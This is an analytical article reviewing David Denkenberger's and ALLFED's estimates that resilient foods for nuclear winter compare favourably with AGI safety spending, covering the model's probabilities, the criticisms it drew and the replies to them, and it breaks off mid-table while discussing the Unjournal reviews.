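# Criticisms of David Denkenberger's cost-effectiveness estimates for resilient foods, and his replies

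## The estimates of 2017 and 2018 and how they were calculated

Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce with little or no sunlight, or in a much colder climate. Examples in the EA Forum's *Resilient food* entry include seaweed, protein from microbes that feed on natural gas, quickly built greenhouses, and cold-tolerant crops moved to regions where they could still grow. These foods would most likely be needed in a nuclear winter, the years of cold and darkness that would follow if a nuclear war burned enough cities for the soot to block the sun. A very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could have a similar effect.

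Denkenberger, an associate professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Canterbury, co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) to research and promote these foods. He donates half his income to it. According to its job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer (CEO)* (2026), ALLFED is an alliance of three charities in the United States, Britain and Australia, with team members in over a dozen countries.

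Denkenberger's best-known claim, from *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods than AI now* (October 2017), is that about $100 million of planning, research and development for resilient foods could do roughly as much for the long-term future, per dollar, as work on AGI safety. AGI safety is the effort to prevent a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every human task at least as well as people can. The comparison was ambitious because he was writing for effective altruists, who look for the most good per dollar and already ranked AGI safety near the top. He did not advocate cutting AGI safety funding, in 2017 or in the 2018 update. He wanted more money for both causes, which on his figures also saved lives in the present generation more cheaply than the best global health charities.

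### The chain of probabilities

Denkenberger built the model in Guesstimate, an online tool for Monte Carlo calculations. The model estimates the probability, per dollar spent, of averting an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The user gives each uncertain input a range, and the software repeatedly draws a random value for every input and calculates the result. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

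Denkenberger estimated that around 6 billion people would die if the sun were blocked for five years and the world had about half a year's food in store. He did not rely on a nuclear winter killing everyone outright, which few people think it would do. A famine on that scale might end civilization, and the survivors might never rebuild it, perhaps because the easily reached fossil fuels and ores are gone, or because the stable climate of the last 10,000 years does not return. So four things have to go wrong in a row. The first two columns below are his figures, and the medians and means are approximations calculated from them.

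| Step | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war, per year | 0.02% | 7% | 0.37% | 1.8% |
| Collapse of agriculture, given the war | 6% | 40% | 15% | 18% |
| Loss of civilization, given that collapse | 45% | 85% | 62% | 63% |
| No recovery of civilization | 0.3% | 30% | 3% | 8% |

The range for war comes from a published analysis of accidental war alone, and its 7% end soon drew criticism. For the second step, Denkenberger used his own research. In *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2017) estimated a chance of about 20% that a full-scale war would collapse conventional agriculture and starve the country. The other two ranges come from informal polls. Of about ten people at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco and about ten more at a disaster-risk conference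 in Davos, most thought that civilization would not survive five years without agriculture. About 20 people at a meeting in Gothenburg gave their views on recovery, and Denkenberger then lowered the median of their answers somewhat and widened the range.

Most of the inputs follow a lognormal distribution. The median of each is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range (the square root of their product), which for war is 0.37% a year. The mean is higher than the median because a lognormal distribution has a long tail of high values. For war, the mean is nearly five times the median.

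Multiply the four medians and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

0.0037 × 0.15 × 0.62 × 0.03 ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Multiply the four means and it is

0.018 × 0.18 × 0.63 × 0.08 ≈ 0.00016, or about 2 in 10,000,

which is the mean that Denkenberger reported. The answers differ by a factor of about 16, and the high tails of just two inputs, war and non-recovery, account for nearly all of it. There is nothing improper in using the mean, since an expected value is what the comparison needs. But anyone who doubts that the yearly chance of war could be as high as 7%, or the chance of non-recovery as high as 30%, is doubting the part of the model that does most of the work.

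This hand calculation is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Denkenberger used a different distribution for some inputs, one that cannot exceed 100%, and he warned that some outputs could change by a factor of two each time the model loaded. His reported range for the yearly risk, from 5 in 10 million to 2 in 1,000, has a geometric mean near 3 in 100,000, which suggests a median rather higher than the one above. He also described the expected chance of war as about 1% a year, whereas the lognormal formula gives 1.8%. For their American paper, Denkenberger and Pearce took a figure of about 0.3% a year from the literature, which is close to the median chance.

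The last step of the calculation was the effect of preparation. Denkenberger estimated that resilient foods had a 1.2% to 8% chance of preventing the loss of civilization as things stood, and a 35% to 75% chance after the planning and research. These were his earlier estimates of the chance of feeding everyone, which he considered harder than saving civilization, so he regarded them as cautious. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that ranks causes, he estimated that around 10% of people would survive on stored food alone, maybe 30% if countries merely knew about the foods in time, and 60% to 80% with real preparation.

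So preparation cuts the annual risk roughly in half, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Denkenberger assumed that the plans would stay useful for 5 to 50 years, with a mean of about 20, which gives a total risk reduction of 2 in 1,000. Dividing that by a mean cost of about $80 million gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar. His simulation gave 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

The model has a second branch for 10% shortfalls, which are sudden losses of about a tenth of world food production. A regional nuclear war could cause one, or an eruption like the one behind the "year without a summer" of 1816. Denkenberger and Pearce had estimated in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally* (2016) that such a shortfall has about a 1% chance per year and would kill about 500 million people in expectation. The world could in principle absorb the loss by wasting less food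 and feeding less grain to animals, but prices would rise beyond what the poor can pay. Denkenberger gave a shortfall only a 0.2% to 5% chance of ending civilization, so in 2017 this branch added only about a tenth as much per dollar as the nuclear war branch.

### From the average dollar to the next dollar

For AGI safety, Denkenberger borrowed a model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which drew on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) later described its steps: estimating the probability of an AGI catastrophe, estimating what fraction of that probability one more researcher would remove, and dividing by the cost of that researcher's career. In 2017 the result was 8 × 10⁻¹² per dollar, making resilient foods about three times as cost-effective as AGI safety.

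The two figures are not yet directly comparable, because the one for resilient foods is an average over the first $100 million, while the one for AGI safety is the marginal good done by one more dollar on top of an expected $3 billion. To convert one into the other, Denkenberger assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent.

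The argument for this assumption comes from Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*, which considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, and where the hard problems are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. If people solve the easy problems first, each new order of magnitude of difficulty will contain about as many problems as the last but take ten times the resources to solve. Each doubling of total resources then produces about the same benefit.

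If the total benefit is *k* × ln(*C*), where *C* is cumulative spending and *k* is a constant, the next dollar is worth *k*/*C*. Denkenberger estimated that less than $1 million had gone into resilient foods so far, mostly as volunteer time. Going from $1 million to $100 million adds a benefit of *k* × ln(100), or 4.6*k*, which averages *k* divided by 21.5 million for each of the $99 million spent. The first of those dollars is worth *k* divided by 1 million, about 20 times the average. The last is worth about a fifth of the average (Denkenberger's detailed estimate used a sixth). An average cost-effectiveness 3 times that of AGI safety therefore became 60 times for the next dollar and 0.5 times for the 100 millionth.

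The ratio of 60 therefore depends heavily on how much money is counted as already spent. Denkenberger acknowledged that tens of millions of dollars could already have gone into developing some of the same foods for other reasons. He left that money out of the estimate for the next dollar because the first jobs on his list, such as working out how to reach national leaders through the media in a catastrophe, were cheap and did not need it. Had he started at $10 million, the next dollar would have been worth about 4 times the average, and the ratio would have been nearer 12. Cotton-Barratt himself cautioned that the approximation can fail towards the beginning of a field, and resilient foods were at that stage.

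Denkenberger also ran a cruder check, which compared only the size of each risk and the money going to it. He took the expected risk this century as 4% for AGI and 1.6% for agricultural catastrophes, and assumed that progress was equally easy on both. He treated resilient foods as one of about ten ways to tackle nuclear winter, so $100 million spent on them counted as $1 billion spent on the whole problem. The ratios were 100 for the next dollar, 5 on average and 1 for the 100 millionth. They agree well with the detailed model, but the two calculations are not fully independent, because the 1.6% comes from that model and both assume logarithmic returns.

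The $3 billion for AGI safety was a guess, and it included about $1 billion that Denkenberger believed OpenAI already had. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods than AI now* objected that the $1 billion was only a pledge, and later found a tax filing that listed OpenAI's 2016 income as $13 million. In the cruder check, a smaller sum for AGI safety makes the next dollar spent on it more valuable, so the correction weakens the case for resilient foods.

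### What changed in 2018

Denkenberger published a revised model in November 2018, and every ratio rose at least fivefold.

| Spending on resilient foods | Ratio to AGI safety, 2017 | Ratio to AGI safety, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 60 | 300 |
| Average of the first $100 million | 3 | 15 |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 0.5 | 3 |

The main change was a broader definition of long-term harm. The 2017 model counted only a collapse of civilization with no recovery. Denkenberger now also counted the possibilities that a traumatised world might be more prone to later catastrophes, such as global totalitarianism, and that the war might leave people with worse values, which AGI could then lock in. He stopped multiplying separate probabilities for collapse and non-recovery, and instead used one number for each catastrophe, the percentage of humanity's far-future potential that it would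 destroy.

He got that number from a survey he sent to 31 researchers who study global catastrophes. He received seven answers, including his own. On average, respondents estimated that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 17% of far-future potential and that a 10% food shortfall would destroy 5%. They also thought that ALLFED's work had already averted 4% of the loss from nuclear war and 5% of the loss from a food shortfall, and that spending about $100 million more would avert a further 17% and 25%, respectively.

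In the 2017 chain, by contrast, the last three steps multiply to a loss of about 1% per nuclear war. The estimated harm of a war therefore rose about eighteenfold, but the average ratio rose only fivefold. Two changes limited the rise in the ratio. Preparation was estimated to avert 17% of the harm in the survey, compared with about half in the earlier model, and Denkenberger replaced some badly behaved distributions in the AGI model, which doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of AGI safety. The 10% shortfalls raised the ratio, because they now mattered as much as nuclear war. Denkenberger had increased their expected frequency to 3% a year, and the estimated harm of each one had risen from about 0.13% of far-future potential to 5%.

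Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who worked on the model, did not accept that last step. He filled in a version with his own numbers and rated preparation for 10% shortfalls two orders of magnitude less cost-effective than preparation for nuclear war. Denkenberger placed himself somewhere in between. He also said that his own answers tended to be near the survey's median, so the mean used in the model was more favourable to resilient foods than his answers were.

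He thought the probability that resilient foods are more cost-effective than AGI safety was a more robust result than any ratio between the two. He put it at about 60% for the 100 millionth dollar, which is modest given a mean ratio of 3, because the high tail again raises the mean. For the next dollar, the post gives about 95% in its summary and about 90% in its results. Sandberg's narrower ranges gave about 80% for the 100 millionth dollar and nearly 100% for the next.

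### Early objections and the problem of deterrence

Denkenberger raised several objections to his own case, including that donors should perhaps wait for a study of nuclear war funded by the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. He answered that the study would not assign probabilities to its war scenarios, and the chance of war was the largest uncertainty in his model. He also said that each year without preparation carried about a 0.01% additional chance of existential catastrophe. Even if nuclear war could not end civilization, he argued, the 10% shortfalls alone would keep $100 million of spending competitive. This is doubtful on his own 2017 figures, because the shortfalls contributed 3 × 10⁻¹² per dollar, less than half the figure for AGI safety.

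Denkenberger granted that the model might understate the risk from AGI, and that a higher figure could reduce how much should be spent on resilient foods, though he doubted it would reduce it to zero. He also knew that cost-effectiveness estimates tend to get worse with scrutiny, as the charity evaluator GiveWell had found with its own. He expected his to improve because he had left out deliberate nuclear attacks, supervolcanoes and large asteroids, and had counted only about 20 years of benefit from preparation, compared with a century in the AGI model. The estimate did improve in 2018, but mostly because of the wider definition of harm and the survey.

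The reader DCM also asked in 2017 whether a food plan that made nuclear war less deadly might lead governments to build more weapons, or deadlier ones such as cobalt bombs, until the threat was as terrible as before. Nuclear powers still rely on mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would perish. Missile shields encourage the same buildup.

Denkenberger replied that being able to kill half an enemy's population is enough to deter it. He thought even 100 warheads would be enough, since they could kill as many people as died in the Second World War. He considered a missile shield more dangerous because it could remove deterrence altogether and make a first strike attractive. He also quoted an earlier paper on moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once a backup exists. According to that paper, Mikhail Gorbachev did name the nuclear winter studies as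 a motive for reducing the Soviet arsenal, but arsenals had stayed large enough to cause a nuclear winter anyway, and a food plan also covers volcanic eruptions that nobody can prevent.

In 2018 he accounted for the problem by deducting 4% from the effectiveness of preparation for nuclear war, and 2% for 10% shortfalls. He thought that leaders deciding in the heat of the moment whether to launch would give little consideration to famine in countries outside the war, but that arsenals might grow over time. The 4% is a smaller concession than it sounds, because if preparation averts 17% of the harm, losing 4% of that benefit is equivalent to making nuclear war less than 1% more likely or more damaging. An increase of about a fifth in likelihood or damage would cancel the whole benefit.

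Denkenberger and colleagues later tried to derive the deduction from Cold War evidence. The nuclear winter studies raised the expected death toll of a war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, and arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. Because the marginal warheads target less populated areas, the potential damage fell by perhaps 10%. A 10% fall in response to a 1,000% rise is an elasticity of 0.01, which they translated into a 1% deduction. A single historical episode is weak evidence, and Sandberg chose an even lower figure because the Soviet Union was also running out of money. If the elasticity means that preparation would raise the damage of a war by 1%, the true figure would have to be about 20 times higher for the food plan to do more harm than good. It would be about that high in DCM's scenario, in which governments rearm until the expected toll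 returns to its previous level.

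## The first objections, 2018 to 2022: how likely nuclear war is, and whether anyone would use the plans

In the comments on the 2018 update, a reader objected that the top of Denkenberger's range for nuclear war, 7% a year, was implausible even as a 95th percentile. That risk would mean a war about every 14 years, and there had been none in some 75 years. The calculation supports the objection, since at 7% a year the chance of getting through 72 years without a war is 0.93⁷², or about 1 in 190. Denkenberger could not easily give up the high end, because it pulled his mean so far above his median.

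### The fault tree behind the 7%

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram that breaks a disaster down into the smaller failures that would have to coincide.

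False alarms are at the bottom of the tree. Between 1977 and 1983, American operators held 43 to 255 conferences a year about signs of a possible missile launch. They call a more serious conference if a second type of sensor seems to confirm the first, and each year had either two of these or none. The president is involved only at the next level, and would have at most half an hour to decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of one alarm that had gone that far in either country, in 1995, when Russian systems mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile.

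The model multiplies the rate of alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the top level and the chance that the leader then launches. It treats crises separately because operators would act on weaker evidence during a crisis. A crisis has about a 2% or 3% chance of starting in a given year and lasts two to four weeks, yet crises account for about half the total risk.

Nobody has launched in response to a false alarm, so there is no failure rate to measure. Barrett and colleagues handled such cases with Bayesian updating. They first treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), then adjusted for the number of times the failure could have happened and did not. After *n* such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). If the 1995 rocket is the only occasion on which a leader faced the decision, the formula gives a one in three chance that the next leader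 would launch. They acknowledged that the method was better at producing a range than a best estimate, and that its shortcomings were perhaps clearest in this case.

They estimated a mean of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. They thought their crisis rate was probably too high because it came mostly from the Cold War, but they also thought the model left out many ways the system could fail.

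### What 72 years without a war are worth

Sandberg's version of the model omitted the fault tree and applied the same updating to the whole historical record. A uniform prior and 72 years without a nuclear war give an annual probability of 1/74, or about 1.4%. Sandberg then lowered this to 0.7%.

The halving was a defensible judgement. A uniform prior starts from an average risk of 50% a year, which is implausibly high. The Jeffreys prior, also a standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight on very low and very high rates and gives 0.5/73, or 0.7%. The choice between these two priors therefore changes the estimate by a factor of two. The 2022 paper by Denkenberger and colleagues is less clear about this. It attributes the 0.7% to a "maximum entropy prior" and 77 years without nuclear war, but that would normally mean the uniform prior, which gives 1.3% after 77 years and would take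 141 years to reach 0.7%.

Denkenberger conceded in 2018 that taking into account the absence of nuclear war so far would cut off the high tail of his range. He kept the range anyway, because the fault tree covered only inadvertent war between two countries and left out deliberate attacks, accidental detonations that escalate, and any war involving China. He used the size of a country's economy as a rough guide to how much material could burn, and by that measure China had overtaken the United States. He thought about 300 Chinese warheads aimed at the densest American or Russian cities, plus thousands fired in return, could block the sun.

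Including the other routes to war raises the total, but the record since 1945 doesn't support 7%, because there has been no deliberate or accidental nuclear war in that time either. The point about China is stronger, since a Chinese war on that scale has been possible for much less time and the record provides little evidence of how likely it is.

He told the reader that about 1% was the right order of magnitude and that the conclusions would probably change little. The first claim is reasonable, but the second depends on which conclusion one means. Updating the lognormal curve from his 2017 model on 72 years without nuclear war lowers the mean from 1.8% to about 0.4%. (Counting only the years since 1975, when the present warning systems were introduced, gives nearly the same answer.) In the 2018 model, the 100 millionth dollar was 3 times as cost-effective as AGI safety, and nuclear war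 accounted for about half of that. With the lower mean, the ratio would be roughly 1.8, and most of it would come from the 10% shortfalls, the part of the model that Sandberg did not accept.

Denkenberger pointed out that the next dollar spent on resilient foods was worth about a hundred times as much as the 100 millionth, so someone a hundred times more pessimistic about resilient foods should still be about 60% confident that the next dollar is more cost-effective than AGI safety. That follows from his model, but the factor of a hundred comes from the assumption of logarithmic returns, and the argument doesn't support spending the rest of the $100 million.

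### Whether a war would darken the sky

The same reader asked about a 2018 study in which Jon Reisner and colleagues argued that earlier work on nuclear winter was wrong. Denkenberger replied that people who had studied the question tended to put the chance of nuclear winter after a full-scale war near 100% or near 0%. His own Monte Carlo analysis gave about a 20% chance that crops would fail almost completely where they are now grown. The figure was that low because he gave substantial weight to attacks on industry or on the enemy's missiles, which would burn less material than attacks on cities. If both sides aimed for the most casualties, he would put the chance at about 50%.

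That is a moderate position, and the 2017 model had a separate step for the chance of nuclear winter. In the 2018 model, each survey respondent gave a single figure for the harm of a war and had to factor in that chance themselves, so a reader persuaded by Reisner could no longer change one number to see how the result changed. Denkenberger noted that a war could damage the long-term future even without a nuclear winter, for instance through worse values. But resilient foods would do much less about that kind of damage, because their main purpose is to prevent famine.

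The 2022 paper does not make the disagreement clear. Denkenberger and colleagues cite Reisner's study as their source for about 1.5°C of global cooling after a war between India and Pakistan, although Reisner's group had set out to dispute such results.

Denkenberger conceded more on climate change. The reader thought farmers could adapt faster than the climate changed over a century, and Denkenberger agreed that the speed of a loss matters more than its size. Nuclear winter would cut production by roughly 100% in a year and the smaller shocks would cut it by 10%, while 5°C of warming over a century might reduce it by 0.2% a year.

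### The complaint of 2021 and the revised model

The war estimate came up again in December 2021, in discussion of a round of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as one of the round's advisers. In his account of the round, Mowshowitz reported a complaint about ALLFED's honesty. According to the complaint, ALLFED had surveyed people for a range of war probabilities and averaged them, without adjusting for the fact that each year without a war is evidence for the lower probabilities over the higher ones. The critics objected most to ALLFED leaving the error in after someone had pointed it out.

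Mowshowitz himself was less critical, and still found ALLFED a very good investment after doing his own rough calculation. He also thought that effective altruists encouraged such estimates by rewarding whoever could write down the largest impact. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave ALLFED $1,154,000 through the fund.

ALLFED denied that it had made a mistake. It replied that Mowshowitz had the source wrong, because the figure came from the fault tree and not from a survey. It argued that Barrett and colleagues had already used the absence of failures to update two probabilities, the chance that an alarm reaches the top level and the chance that a leader then launches, so updating the final result on the absence of war would count the same evidence twice. ALLFED also repeated the points about deliberate war and China, and cited a sensitivity test, later criticised by Alex Bates, in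 which the conclusion reversed only when three to five major inputs were set to pessimistic values at once.

The double-counting argument is partly right. If the fault tree contained a full record of every alarm and how it ended, the absence of war would follow from that record and add no information. But the tree also needs inputs that Barrett and colleagues did not update in this way, such as the chance of a crisis. They used the absence of war since 1975 as an outside check on their answer, but the check was weak because 37 years without war could rule out only a mean above 8%. Denkenberger had not used this defence in 2018, when he agreed that updating would remove the high tail but argued that other routes to war made up for it.

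Another reader thought the objection was really about the future. Suppose there is an even chance that the yearly risk is 20% or 1%. The average is 10.5%, and ten years at that rate would give a 67% chance of war. The true chance is about 49% (the reader wrote 45%, apparently from a misplaced bracket), because if the first few years pass without a war, the risk was probably 1% all along. Denkenberger's original method, which multiplied one yearly risk by about 20 years of benefit, therefore overstated the total even if the starting figure was correct, and the fault tree's handling of past alarms does not address this.

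Denkenberger contacted Mowshowitz, and they spent several hours on the phone. The paper that came out in February 2022 had a new war estimate. For the S model, the version filled in partly from the survey, Denkenberger and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a curve confined to values between 0 and 1, to the fault tree's results and updated it on 47 years without war. Such an update is simple, because each peaceful year adds one to the curve's second parameter. The published parameters are 0.61 and 77.19, so before the update they were 0.61 and 30.19. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both:

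0.61 / 30.8 ≈ 2.0% before, and 0.61 / 77.8 ≈ 0.8% after.

The paper gives the second figure as 0.76%. It then lowers the estimate for each further year of peace, which gives an average of about 0.6% over the period when the plans would be useful, with a range of 0.006% to 2%. In the E model, which uses Sandberg's figures, the average is about 0.5%.

This was a larger concession than ALLFED's own argument required. If the fault tree already reflected the evidence up to 2012, just the ten years since then were new, and they would have lowered the mean only to 1.5%. The authors instead updated on the whole period since 1975. To avoid overclaiming, they also added nothing for deliberate war or for China. The resulting estimate is probably a little low for all full-scale nuclear war, but it is much easier to defend than the old one.

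The change barely affected the headline results, as a comparison of the 2021 preprint by Denkenberger and colleagues with the published version shows.

| Confidence that resilient foods beat AGI safety | Preprint, 2021 | Published paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| S model, 100 millionth dollar | 86% | 84% |
| S model, next dollar | 99% | 98% |
| E model, 100 millionth dollar | 95% | 93% |
| E model, next dollar | 99% | 99% |

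The S model's estimates of cost-effectiveness span a factor of about 1,000, so dividing one input by three drops few of them below AGI safety's. The revision also did not change the 10% shortfalls, which contribute about as much as nuclear war in that model. The survey's mean estimate of the harm from a full-scale war had risen from 17% of far-future potential in 2018 to 42%, which offset most of the drop in risk. Multiplying harm by yearly probability gives an expected loss of about 0.25% a year, against 0.31% in 2018.

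Mowshowitz added a postscript saying that he was satisfied with the correction and did not doubt Denkenberger's good faith, though he thought people could still argue about the prior. In its review of the year, ALLFED (2022) called the criticism important and acknowledged the concern that its error had favoured its own case. Mowshowitz was right about the updating, and the critics had reason to be annoyed, since the objection had been public for three years. But the correction would not overturn the conclusion of ALLFED's model, as ALLFED said.

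### Whether anyone would use the plans

The value of preparation falls in proportion to the chance of war. Most of that value would disappear if governments ignored the plans in a catastrophe, and the model's estimate of that risk was based only on opinions.

In 2018, Aaron Gertler asked how ALLFED's existing work, mostly papers and workshops, would have saved large numbers of people. The survey respondents had, on average, credited that work with averting 4% to 5% of the long-term loss. Gertler asked whether the work had inspired other organisations, shaped government plans, or taught something to people who would matter in a crisis.

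Denkenberger thought the means were "a little high" but found it plausible that the work could save many lives, or even civilization. He suggested that officials might search the web after the catastrophe, find ALLFED's papers and realise that cooperation could feed everyone. Journalists who knew ALLFED might call and run hopeful stories, or the message might spread on social media. People with some influence in the American, British and Indian governments might pass the message up. Even if governments did nothing, households could produce some of the foods themselves. He added that governments might already have made plans and kept them secret.

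Nearly all of these routes start with somebody finding the right document in time after the disaster. All are possible, but Denkenberger could not name a government that had changed its plans. Sandberg's estimate of the past effect was a tenth as large, at 0.4%.

Sandberg's lower figure also raises a problem for the assumption of logarithmic returns, which makes the next dollar look very cost-effective. ALLFED had spent under $1 million by then. In the E model, that money averted 0.4% of the loss, and roughly $40 million more would avert another 20%, or about 0.5% per million. So if the past spending was close to $1 million, it did no more good per dollar than the later spending would. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar at that point should do about ten times as much good as the later average. The survey's 4% fits the assumption much better, but Denkenberger thought that figure too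 high.

Some critics argued that governments might adopt these foods in a crisis without ALLFED's help, since companies and farmers already make many of them in small quantities. Denkenberger replied in 2019, after the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to improve humanity's long-run prospects, had turned down his proposal on catastrophes that disable electricity. He said that the model already allowed for adoption without further funding. He added that some research, such as animal research, takes a fixed amount of time however much a government spends. He also thought that if people panicked before they learned that everyone could be fed, the chaos would probably prevent anyone from adopting the foods.

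The time that research takes is a good reason to do slow experiments now. The risk of panic is a reason to inform leaders beforehand, which costs much less than $100 million of research and development. That risk also makes success harder, because a plan that officials first find on the web three weeks into a famine may come too late.

The fund manager who explained the rejection thought ALLFED's work was of decent quality but was more broadly hesitant about scenarios of civilizational collapse, and he wanted research that did not assume food was the main route to collapse. Denkenberger replied by describing how famine could lead to extinction. Half a year's food for everyone would last a tenth of the population five years, but only if that tenth could keep it from the rest. If people shared it equally, everyone would starve after six months. Desperate people might also eat the last fish,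 and survivors might not relearn how to hunt and gather. His argument shows that extinction is conceivable but not that it is likely. Among the eight researchers he had surveyed, estimates of cost-effectiveness varied by nearly four orders of magnitude, and the most pessimistic rated the next dollar for ALLFED about as cost-effective as one for AGI safety.

By 2021 Denkenberger was treating a lack of cooperation between countries as a major risk to the plan. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published as *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*, he said that ALLFED's initial modelling assumed global cooperation. Britain, for example, has plenty of seed potatoes but could not grow them in a nuclear winter, so it would have to send them abroad and trust another country to return more food than it had received. As a precedent he cited 2007 and 2008,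 when the world's food production fell short by less than 1% but export bans helped to triple or quadruple the price of rice. He feared that governments might steal food from their neighbours if they expected most people to die, and that a collapse of trade in energy and machine parts would be even worse.

He proposed making agreements in advance and drafting a plan for each country. He expected officials to find faults in the drafts, but they would have something to start from. He also hoped governments would keep trading if they were shown how badly they would do without trade.

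ALLFED had results for that case a year later. With minimal international trade, no changes to the food system and all stored food eaten in the first year, about 19% of the world's people would have enough to eat. If governments instead spread the stored food over several years, culled livestock gradually and cut the use of crops for animal feed and biofuel, the share would rise to about 63%. Adding resilient foods would raise it to about 82%. Rationing and redirecting ordinary food would therefore feed more than twice as many additional people as the new foods. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to be able to take grain from farmers and fuel producers within months and then control what everyone eats for years.

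ALLFED also finished a proposed plan for the United States in 2022. ALLFED estimated that the country could feed over 600 million people in a severe nuclear winter, even if the output of its existing crops fell to around 1% of normal. It also briefed senior officials from several permanent members of the UN Security Council on nuclear winter and possible responses. These efforts give more reason to hope that the plans would be used than relying on a web search after a nuclear war, though the American plan was not government policy.

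## Outside reviews of the model, 2021 to 2023: the survey, the costs and the comparison with AGI safety

In June 2021 the outside researcher Nuño Sempere put his own numbers into ALLFED's 2018 model and got a much less favourable answer. He did so in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021), where he was testing whether explicit probabilities could help people evaluate groups that work on the long-term future. He disagreed heavily with ALLFED's model, but appreciated that ALLFED had published one that others could dispute.

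| | ALLFED, 2018 | Sempere, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparation | $30 million to $200 million | $50 million to $50 billion |
| Share of a nuclear war's long-term harm averted | 3% to 50% | 0% to 5%, later 0% to 15% |
| Chance that the next dollar beats AGI safety | 95% | 50% |
| The same chance at $100 million | 60% | 15% |

Sempere stood by the 50%, which he called "still pretty good", but thought the 15% was probably too low. He expected costs to overrun and cited the Manhattan Project, which began modestly in 1939 and eventually cost nearly $2 billion. His range allowed for serious preparation, with some factories running and supply chains in place before any disaster.

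Denkenberger replied on 26 June that ALLFED was not proposing to build factories in advance. Countries would convert their paper mills after the catastrophe, and companies already sold most of the promising foods. He also thought the model left out the money people would save on food. In *Food Without Sun* (2019), Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues had estimated that without resilient foods people would spend about $90 trillion on stored food and only 10% would survive. If resilient foods sold for $2.50 per dry kilogram, 97% would survive and total spending would be about $20 trillion. For a world of 7.7 billion people, that is roughly $2,700 per survivor instead of $117,000.

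Sempere also misread a range of 3% to 50% as a share of humanity's future impact, and doubted that anyone could affect that much. The range refers to the harm done by a war, which is a much smaller quantity. Denkenberger gave an example in which there is a 10% chance of war in the next 30 years, a war would destroy 10% of far-future potential, and preparation would avert half of that loss. The gain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or half a percentage point. Sempere agreed that he had made a mistake and raised his own range to 0% to 15%, but he left the post unchanged, so his published probabilities are somewhat lower than his corrected inputs would give.

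His costs were also for a larger programme than ALLFED's. He guessed that his estimates of the benefit might be 2 to 10 times lower for ALLFED's cheaper programme. But the geometric mean of ALLFED's cost range is about $77 million, roughly a twentieth of the $1.6 billion in the middle of his range. If his guess is right, ALLFED's programme would do 2 to 10 times as much good per dollar as the one he modelled.

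Sempere's more durable objection was that plans tend to fail partially, go unused or drop out of institutional memory. He doubted that someone with $100 million in 1980, knowing that a pandemic or a financial crisis would come within a century, could have made covid or the 2008 crash more than 10% better. Denkenberger answered that governments had already put billions into pandemic preparedness, whereas he could find no preparation for feeding people through a catastrophe lasting several years, so the first money spent on it should achieve much more. Part of that money would pay for retraining institutions as their staff turned over. Neglect is a good reason to expect cheap early gains, but it doesn't make a plan more likely to work after 30 years of disuse.

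Sempere still thought the case for an organisation in this area was relatively solid. He was less sure about ALLFED's ability to do the work, because some of his colleagues had a poor impression of it, and he wanted independent experts to take a look.

### Whether the gap showed bias

Three months later, Linchuan Zhang (2021) used Sempere's result in a broader argument in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*. Zhang argued that honest errors should fall in both directions, but if people want their own work to look valuable, closer scrutiny will usually lower their estimates. He quoted a consultant who had reread a cost-effectiveness analysis he wrote for a medical device company about a decade earlier. The consultant found that he had made nearly every choice slightly in the device's favour without noticing. The reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable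 on its own.

Zhang praised ALLFED for publishing an analysis at all and said only that the drop in Sempere's version was consistent with motivated reasoning. Sempere replied that ALLFED was "uniquely transparent" rather than uniquely bad, and that his review still found a large impact. Zhang agreed.

One lower estimate is weak evidence of bias, especially as part of the drop came from Sempere's misreading. Zhang also pointed out that an organisation that compares 20 projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if nobody is biased. However, ALLFED corrected the war probability soon afterwards, and that change also went in the direction Zhang would have predicted.

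### The 2022 paper and its three reviewers

Independent experts examined the model after Denkenberger and colleagues had published it in the *International Journal of Disaster Risk Reduction* in February 2022. ALLFED's summary reports at least 84% confidence that resilient foods are more cost-effective than AGI safety. That figure is the model's result, and the authors wrote that very large uncertainty about the model and the underlying theory significantly reduced their overall confidence.

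The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, chose the paper for its first evaluation. As it explained in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, it picked three reviewers with complementary backgrounds, and all of them agreed to sign their reports. They gave these ratings out of 100:

| Reviewer | Field | Overall | Methods | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
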